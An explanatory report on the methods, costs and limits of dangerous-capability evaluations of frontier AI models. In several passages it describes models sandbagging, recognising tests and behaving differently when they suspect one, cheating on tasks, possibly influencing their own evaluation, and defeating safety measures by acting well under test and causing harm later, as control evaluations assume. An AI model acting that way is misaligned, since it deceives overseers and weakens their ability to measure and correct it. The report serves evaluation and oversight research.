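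Some of the new tasks require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks cover some of what the older software tasks left out, and the models' poor results suggest that long horizons on coding tasks don't carry over to every kind of work.

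Open-ended tasks are also expensive to grade. Software can score a coding task in seconds, but a person has to read a proposed evaluation and decide whether it would be useful. If a suite had 228 such tasks, with six attempts at each and an hour to grade each attempt, grading would take 1,368 hours, almost as long as the 1,440 hours of expert work in the example above. METR could reuse the human times for later models, but it would have to pay for grading again with each one.

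## Why does a finished test run not settle the question?

A test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but a failed attempt shows only that the model didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and budget it was given. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found everything the model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful ability.

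Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a cyber benchmark. Another team gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

A simple calculation shows why a failure tells testers less than a success. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability half the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 2% of the time, perhaps because an answer has leaked. After a success, the chance that the model has the ability is 96%. After a failure, it is still

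(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 34%.

If better elicitation raises the detection rate to 90%, the chance that a model has the capability falls to 9% after it fails the test. Testers do most of the work in the table below to raise that rate, and refusal checks need only some of that work.

| Work | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Refusal check |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a helpful-only model | Yes | No, because it measures refusals |
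| Try prompts, tools and more computation | Yes, to get better answers | Partly, to find wording that gets past refusals |
| Train the model further on the task | Sometimes | Rarely, mainly for open-weight models |
| Read transcripts | Yes, to explain failures | A sample, to check the grading model |
| Have experts grade answers | Often | Seldom, once the grading model works |
| Repeat on a new checkpoint | Yes, slowly if people take part | Yes, within minutes or hours |
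| Allow for models that recognise a test | Yes | Yes |
| Compare with a capability threshold | Yes | No, though a company may set a target score |

### Getting the model to do its best

Testers usually start by removing refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes three CBRN tasks on which later checkpoints scored worse than earlier ones. The later checkpoints refused more often, and a helpful-only version scored highly on all three tasks. Without that version's results, the model would have seemed to lose ability during training.

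The next step is to try different prompts and tools. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as asking the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line, generating many answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the computing power.

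The gains vary a great deal between tests, as these results from Anthropic and from McFadyen and colleagues show.

| Change | Test | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental scaffold | Making low-level code faster, Opus 4.6 | Best speed-up rose from 190 to 427 times | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's own agent software instead of a general one | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), GPT-5.2-Codex | 57.5% to 64.7% | Anthropic |
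| Maximum instead of low reasoning effort | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 | 55.1% to 65.4% | Anthropic |
| Maximum instead of high reasoning effort | MCP-Atlas (tool use), Opus 4.6 | 62.7% to 59.5% | Anthropic |
| Prompt urging heavy tool use and early testing | SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 | 80.8% to 81.4% | Anthropic |
| 10 million tokens instead of 1 million | FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), six models | Average gain of 11.7 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
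| 10 million tokens instead of 16,000 | HealthBench (medical conversations), six models | Average gain of 0.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |

Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up on the coding test represents about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. By that estimate, the model's best result was worth slightly less than a day of an expert's time with the standard scaffold and more than a week with the new experimental one.

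Testers can't assume that the maximum effort setting will give the best result, since Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on MCP-Atlas at that setting. They also can't predict where extra computation will help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, though unevenly. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on a cyber defence test with about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models.

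Scores also depend on whether models get feedback. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right. An evaluator has to decide which condition is realistic. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following laboratory advice might wait days to find out.

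Testers can also train the model on the task itself, which the Frontier Model Forum mentions as an option for low-refusal models. This requires examples of the task done well, which for weapons are scarce and dangerous to collect. Barnett and Thiergart add that training on human examples can't draw out abilities that people lack.

### Reading transcripts and grading answers

A model may score zero because it couldn't do the task, because it refused, or because a tool crashed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating faults that are easy to fix, such as a poor prompt, from real limits on what the model can do. Some failures fall in between, because a particular attacker could work around them in some situations but not reliably. Somebody has to read the transcripts to tell these failures apart.

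For Opus 4.6, Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check them for refusals, deliberate errors and half-hearted help. A researcher reviewed every transcript that the grader marked for possible deliberate underperformance or rated as concerning, and found no explicit case of underperformance. If the grader could detect every case, finding none in 1,000 would mean with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.3%, but it could detect only those that leave a visible sign.

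Anthropic also looked for tasks on which the model had become clearly worse during training and found eight among about 200. Three were the CBRN tasks with refusals, two were nearly saturated tests prone to cheating, and one was a cyber test affected by a quirk in the model's behavior in short contexts. Anthropic could not fully explain the other two, both CBRN tasks, although a brief investigation suggested harmless variation.

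Software speeds up this reading but can introduce risks. Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledges that a model with harmful aims could use this role to influence its own evaluation. It considered the risk small for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of such aims. That argument is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence about the model's aims came from the tests.

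Free-form answers also need expert graders. In one Anthropic trial, 20 biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours each, or 400 hours in total, to write reports on new biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Several experts then graded the reports. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders didn't broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, which the scores alone would not have shown.

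### When the checkpoint changes

Some checkpoints of Opus 4.6 did better at CBRN tasks and others at cyber or autonomy tasks, so Anthropic used the highest score that any checkpoint achieved. This is cautious, but it also tends to select lucky results. If five equally able checkpoints each have a random error of 4 points, the best score will on average be almost 5 points too high.

Red teaming and human trials took too long to repeat on every version of the model, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. It then compared the checkpoint's automated test scores with the released model's to argue that the two had similar abilities. The Forum does not yet consider this kind of shortcut reliable. Anthropic also describes its more advanced automated biology tests as largely saturated, so they may miss an important difference between the two.

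Comparisons between models are difficult for a similar reason. In a second Anthropic trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Groups using the older Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures, those using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and those using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. Groups with more time had fewer failures, so the trial can't show which model helped most.

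### How much effort is enough?

Testers could keep trying new prompts and tools indefinitely, so the Forum proposes matching what a relevant attacker would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. The AI Security Institute considers the attacker's skill with elicitation techniques, knowledge of the subject and computing power. Ordinary prompts and well-known jailbreaks might be enough to match a novice, but testers may need to train the model further and use large token budgets to match a well-funded group.

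Matching an attacker's spending on each attempt can cost testers far more than the attack costs. An attacker who spends $1,000 on computation for one target needs to succeed only against that target. Testers who allow $1,000 per attempt, with five attempts at each of 71 puzzles, could spend $355,000.

The results can also suggest when to stop. McFadyen and colleagues measure how quickly a score is still rising at the token limit:

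g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

The measure g is the rise in a model's score, in percentage points, for every tenfold increase in tokens, and a value below 1 counts as levelling off. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 42% with 10 million, g is about 6.6, so a larger budget would probably find more. On UK AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving by this standard at 50 million tokens, so the testers reached the end of their budget before finding the limit of the models' ability.

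Barnett and Thiergart point out that matching attackers works only if testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Access to helpful-only models gives testers an advantage, but they lose it if someone steals the weights. Testers also can't easily match a hostile government, whose capabilities are secret. When the concern is a model acting on its own, there is no attacker whose budget testers could match, and the model might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

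Attackers' methods also improve after release. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for this or treating results as valid for a limited time. A developer that sets a time limit has to pay for some of the testing again, even if the model stays the same.

### Models that recognise a test

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, the Forum considered this a significant risk only if someone instructed the model to do it. Anthropic found no explicit cases in Opus 4.6 but warns that its checks could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never put into words.

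A model can sandbag selectively only if it recognises that it is being tested. Most evidence about this evaluation awareness comes from alignment tests, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness has already influenced the results of such tests.

Ordinary training can make a model mention more often that it is being tested. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that one model mentioned being in an alignment test more often during reinforcement learning, or training by reward, aimed at improving its abilities. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that the rate of such mentions in an open model fell sharply during one stage of training and rose strongly again during reinforcement learning. A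 measurement on one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the next.

A model's statements about being tested are also an unreliable guide to whether it recognises a test. UK AISI found a difference between the two in Opus 4.6, and Anthropic included the findings in the model's system card.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
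| Picked out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests least often but was best at recognising them when asked. A tester who relied on the first row would have concluded that the problem was getting smaller.

Anthropic tried to measure how suspecting a test affects a model's behavior by weakening patterns inside the model that are linked to being in a test. With one of these patterns weakened, the model misbehaved moderately more often in simulated conversations and cooperated more with misuse. A refusal check may therefore overstate how careful a model is with real users. Anthropic also suggests another explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker. A similar investigation found no evidence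 of sandbagging on biology knowledge questions from LAB-Bench.

Apollo Research had this problem with the same model. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no severe misalignment, but the model often said it was in a test. According to the statement Apollo co-wrote for the system card, it expected to learn little about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments". Those would have taken significant time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. The statement adds that Apollo's testing is not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

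Apollo needed time to design new experiments, a delay that faster computers wouldn't remove. It was testing alignment, though, so its decision doesn't show that tests of weapons or hacking ability had failed. UK AISI, using its own tasks and an early checkpoint, saw the model mention tests in only 2.3% of interactions. How often a model mentions tests evidently depends a great deal on the test it is given.

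### From a score to a decision

At Anthropic, specialist teams summarise the results for each type of risk, and a separate team criticises their report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decide which safeguards the model needs. The Forum recommends separating testers from decision-makers in this way so that a product launch doesn't put direct pressure on testers.

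Anthropic divides most of its tests into two kinds. A model that scores below the mark on a "rule-out" test probably lacks the ability being tested, but a higher score doesn't show that the model has it, so the developer needs other evidence. "Rule-in" tests set a higher bar and are meant to identify models that have crossed a threshold, but the decision still depends on all the evidence together.

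Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The model passed the cutoff scores on most of the automated tests of AI research ability, so those tests could not rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to reach that level within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it was likely to, and two thought it already had.

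Anthropic contacted the five who had given the higher estimates and reports that all of them either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. That left none of the 16 with a higher estimate. Following up was reasonable because some of their answers seemed inconsistent. But the system card mentions no similar follow-up with the other 11, so any mistakes in the opposite direction would have gone uncorrected. Anthropic calls this rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model".

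Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they have different weaknesses. Suppose a model fails five tests like the one at the start of this section, each with a 50% chance of detecting the ability. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 50% to about 3%. If all five use the same poor scaffold and would therefore miss the ability together, the chance falls only to 34%, as it would after one test. A long list of evaluations in a system card is therefore less reassuring if they all use the same software and checkpoint.

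Experts can agree on every score and still disagree about the risk. Suppose two of them accept that a model doubles an attacker's chance of success. One expects a serious attempt every ten years, with a 1% chance of success without the model, so the model adds about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. The other expects one attempt a year, with a 10% chance without the model, so it adds 10 points. Their estimates differ a hundredfold, and repeating the evaluation would not reduce the difference.

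In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that they have considered every important threat, that the test tasks resemble real ones, and that elicitation was good enough. They think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions. Anthropic acknowledges that it has a limited understanding of who might use its models for weapons and which abilities would help them, partly because it can't access some of the relevant information.

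Thresholds can also change. Anthropic originally treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the virus-protocol trial as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8. This made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose 6.6 failures were well above both thresholds, but a later model that averaged three would trigger only the old warning. Anthropic's reason is that even a few errors can stop a complex protocol from working in a real laboratory. That may be right, but a developer that changes a threshold after seeing results from earlier rounds has to work harder to convince outsiders.

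In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under its existing safeguards but thought the process behind the decision was breaking down. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, he argues that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume the model has that ability or accept that its tests were not good enough. Anthropic says its tests covered short tasks, while the threshold requires a model to work reliably on long ones and to collaborate. Both views are compatible with the same scores. As a precaution, Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that met its standard for models above the threshold.

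## Which parts can be made faster or cheaper?

Developers can save time by running the slow tests only on the models that need them, testing several models in one trial, or adding safeguards before they have the results. They can also start testing earlier or give some of the work to forecasters and AI systems. Each of these options loses some information or shifts the burden to someone else.

### Screening with cheap tests first

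According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers set a threshold for training computation and exempt most models below it from a full assessment. Models expected to score well below the frontier on general reasoning benchmarks are typically exempt too. For the rest, staff can track benchmark scores and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next token) during training. They have reason to test more closely if results depart sharply from the usual pattern or if a score is surprisingly low, which may mean that the test is broken or that the model is underperforming on purpose.

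Suppose a developer trains ten models a year and a full assessment takes ten working days. Assessing them all takes 100 days. If a two-day screen clears seven of the ten, the total falls to 50.

The amount of computation used to train a specialised model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Smith, Rose and colleagues point out in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* that some leading biological tools need fairly little training computation. Their example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes. The Forum's version of the rule makes an exception for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

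Screening fails if a model gains a dangerous ability that the cheap tests don't register, because the developer then skips the test that would have found it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They put dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that tests can miss an ability but never report one that isn't there. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is

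1 − e^(−r × d),

where d is how far the model has gone past the threshold and r is the sensitivity of the tests in that range. With r at 2, in arbitrary units, a developer has a 63% chance of noticing a model that is half a unit past the threshold, and a 95% chance once it is 1.5 units past. If the developer has no tests for that range, r is zero and so is the chance of noticing, however dangerous the model is.

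Bova and colleagues used simulations, and screening is harder in practice because real abilities don't lie on a single scale. A model could improve at one dangerous task without improving on general benchmarks. In cyber tests, a gain of about two percentage points per step can double the number of complete attacks, yet be too small to notice in puzzle scores. The Forum also notes that new abilities such as computer use may need separate assessment, even in a model that scores lower on older benchmarks.

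Developers can make the screen safer by including a few hard tasks. Ten attempts at a 32-step cyber range cost at most about $4,300 at the prices assumed earlier, which is little compared with the harm that could come from missing a jump in capability. Developers could also fully assess one of the seven cleared models, chosen at random. That would raise the total in the example from 50 days to 60, and over time it would show how often the screen wrongly clears a model.

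### Human trials twice a year

In a post for METR, Righetti proposes running large randomised trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and relying on benchmarks for releases in between. The trials would show how informative the benchmark results are.

Testing several models in one trial saves money because fixed costs, such as task design and the laboratory, are much the same whether the participants use one model or three. If two-thirds of the Active Site trial's $1.9 million was fixed, the rest comes to about $4,100 per participant. Three separate trials of three models would cost $5.7 million. On the same assumption, one trial with three model groups and a shared internet-only group would need about 306 people and cost $2.5 million. But if the people in the shared group happen to be unusually good or bad at laboratory work, all three comparisons will be wrong in the same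 direction.

A trial every six months would still lag behind the models. Active Site published its results nearly six months after its last session. If later trials took as long to publish, each result would be about six months old when it appeared and a year old when the next one replaced it. Righetti thinks experienced teams can work faster without losing rigour. For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, he also suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models come out.

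Benchmarks can fill the gaps between trials only if their scores predict laboratory results. So far the main evidence is one trial, in which models that had outscored experts on written tests produced no clear gain in laboratory work. Two trials a year would add four comparisons in two years, each with a wide margin of error. Until then, a developer wouldn't know how large a rise in a benchmark score should cause concern.

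The plan also assumes that a developer can change a release afterwards. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a company that runs its model on its own servers can tighten the filters for every user, but a company that has published the weights can't. Righetti accepts that his proposal doesn't work when the weights are published, or when even a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

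A developer of open-weight models would have to either finish a trial before release or rely on an earlier trial of a closed model that was at least as capable. Relying on an earlier trial would be much cheaper, but it would miss the danger that users could train the open model further on specialist material, which participants in the earlier trial could not do.

### Adding safeguards before the evidence is clear

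In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the company applied the safeguards it reserves for "High" biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI followed the same approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to restrict 25 days before it reached a conclusion about the model's cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified the model as Critical (OpenAI,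 *Path to Astra*, 2026), and it began a limited release two days later.

Precautions also burden users. Claude Opus 4 refused most of SecureBio's questions about human pathogens, and legitimate researchers ask similar ones. A test made up of sensitive questions exaggerates how often an ordinary biologist would be refused, but even a low rate can block many legitimate questions. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.5% of a million such questions a week, it would block 260,000 in a year, roughly the time it might take to prepare and run a trial.

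Restricted access has a similar drawback in cybersecurity. The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. Security staff outside that group can't use them to find weaknesses in their own networks.

Righetti notes that filters for CBRN content probably took teams of engineers months to build. He wants developers to build them before a trial shows they are needed, and to decide in advance which trial results would make them mandatory. Developers who deploy filters early can also use customer complaints to reduce wrongful refusals.

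Developers who add safeguards as a precaution replace some tests of the model with tests of those safeguards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. Automated checks can do part of that testing, but SecureBio couldn't establish within eight days whether a determined user could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. Developers also still need capability evaluations, because without them they would have little basis for deciding that a safeguard is stricter than necessary and relaxing it.

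### Testing during training, with evaluators inside the company

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should slow down so that safety work can keep up. His first proposed step was for each leading developer to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

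Embedding evaluators inside AI companies could remove some of the delays that outside testers face, such as METR's wait for OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An evaluator in the same building could ask the engineers directly, and could find broken tests long before the final version of the model was ready. OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but testers can't learn from a checkpoint alone how the company trained the model or what it plans to change.

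By late November 2026, Anthropic had done more than OpenAI to carry out the commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions.

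A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower.

| Evaluator | Company | Reported access | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, with tools like those of the company's own assessors | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records | Whether models secretly work against their developers |
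| METR | OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Misaligned behaviour, and how well OpenAI monitors for it |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the inner workings of models | Debugging and alignment during training |

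Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, can ask for redactions, and has barred it from publishing results about models used only inside the company. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will report which access requests OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

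Apollo's terms also let it publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Both comments appear in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

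Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they don't fulfill Altman's pledge, and the published terms support that conclusion. OpenAI has carried out part of the pledge and may still carry out the rest.

OpenAI's first pilots cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so even full access there would not shorten the slowest capability evaluations, such as tests of whether a novice could make a virus with a model's help. Anthropic's programme could come closer to testing this, since SecureBio is also one of its evaluators.

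Embedded evaluation is also expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. One company's share, $200 million a year, would pay for about 105 trials the size of Active Site's. Evaluators would run out of people able to run the trials long before spending that much.

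Evaluators who work inside a company may also become less independent of it. More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum that calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose their terms of access and have no other significant business with the developer. Goodfire's work fits this model least well, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if the findings don't affect the company's decisions.

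Evaluators can also avoid launch deadlines by assessing models at regular intervals, which doesn't require them to work inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a four-week window. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Regular assessments suit dangers that arise before release, but a model finished just after one window closes has to wait for the next.

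### Asking forecasters instead of running a trial

Forecasting a trial's result takes experts far less time than running the trial. The Forecasting Research Institute tested how accurate such forecasts are by asking 77 people to predict the Active Site results before publication. The participants were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows each group's median forecast of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

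| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The errors are too large to be explained by chance alone. Four of the 77 people in the model group succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13% for the true success rate, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was too high. Their forecast for the internet group was well within that group's interval of about 2% to 15%. They knew roughly how hard the work was for beginners but overestimated how much the models would help.

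A developer that had relied on the overall median would have expected models to more than double the success rate, so it might have tightened its safeguards. Forecasts can also be too low. After learning the results, the forecasters predicted a success rate of only 7% with models if someone repeated the trial in 2026. But researchers have since found that 2026 models give more accurate laboratory advice, and the Institute notes that benchmark scores have outpaced most short-term forecasts.

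Forecasts are more useful for deciding which trials to run. The Institute asked forecasters how different trial results would change their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% given a fivefold uplift. Given the actual result, it fell to 0.2% and their estimates moved closer together. If no plausible result would change anyone's estimate, evaluators could skip the trial and save the $1.9 million.

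### Letting AI systems do the work

AI systems already save evaluators a lot of reading. METR's staff read only the 27 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that a monitoring program had flagged for possible cheating. They didn't read the other 358, so it is unclear how much cheating the monitor missed. Checking a monitor properly uses up some of the time it saves. If staff had read 59 of the unflagged runs at random and found no cheating, they could have been 95% confident that the rate among the unflagged runs was below 5%. That would still allow for up to 17 missed cases, more than the 14 that staff confirmed among the flagged runs.

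Developers can use the model under test to repair the testing software, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, but that model could then influence its own results. Using a different developer's model would reduce this risk, though two models trained on similar material may overlook the same things.

METR found in 2026 that AI systems are much worse at inventing evaluations. A model could still draft routine questions for experts to correct. That would save less on weapons tests, because the hard part is already finding people who can check the answers. The Forum thinks automation may shorten assessments in future but doesn't estimate by how much.

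### Should long evaluations give way to tests of safeguards?

Some researchers think developers should spend less on measuring what models can do, partly because the results go out of date quickly. LAB-Bench cost an estimated $2.9 million, but about two months after its release in July 2024 it was of little use for showing that models fell short of experts. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its task of correcting laboratory protocols, close to the 79% that experts achieved with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

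Another objection is that the results may not apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make them informative about other settings. Longer tests don't necessarily help. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said that testing whole systems and groups of agents adds sources of variation to the result.

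Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, predicted in early 2025 that developers would soon be unable to argue that their models were too weak to be dangerous. He favours control evaluations, which assume that a model is trying to defeat its safety measures and test whether it can. People play the adversary and suggest strategies, such as behaving well during tests and causing harm later. If the model still can't get past the measures, the developer can argue for safety without relying on the model being incompetent.

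Smith and colleagues go further for specialised biological tools. They would start with the scientific literature and interviews with experts, and build evaluations only where those leave an important question unanswered. This approach costs less, covers more tools and avoids creating tests from which someone could learn a step towards making a weapon. They limit the argument to such tools and still consider evaluations important for frontier models.

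These criticisms are strong against expensive question sets that become too easy for models within months, but weaker against trials. The virologists in the forecasting study knew the literature, but they expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, when 6.6% did. Reading and interviews would not have corrected that error.

Tests of safeguards aren't a quick replacement for capability evaluations either. Control evaluations also need skilled people to play the adversary, and Lawrence Chan, then at METR, told the publication Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such methods. Control evaluations depend on knowing what a model can do, because a monitor that catches a weak model may miss a stronger one. Evaluators therefore have to measure capability again whenever the model improves.

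Whether a long evaluation is worth running depends mostly on the decision it informs. If a company will keep the same filters on its model whatever the result, it gains little by waiting. A company about to publish a model's weights has far more reason to wait, because it can't rely on filters afterwards.
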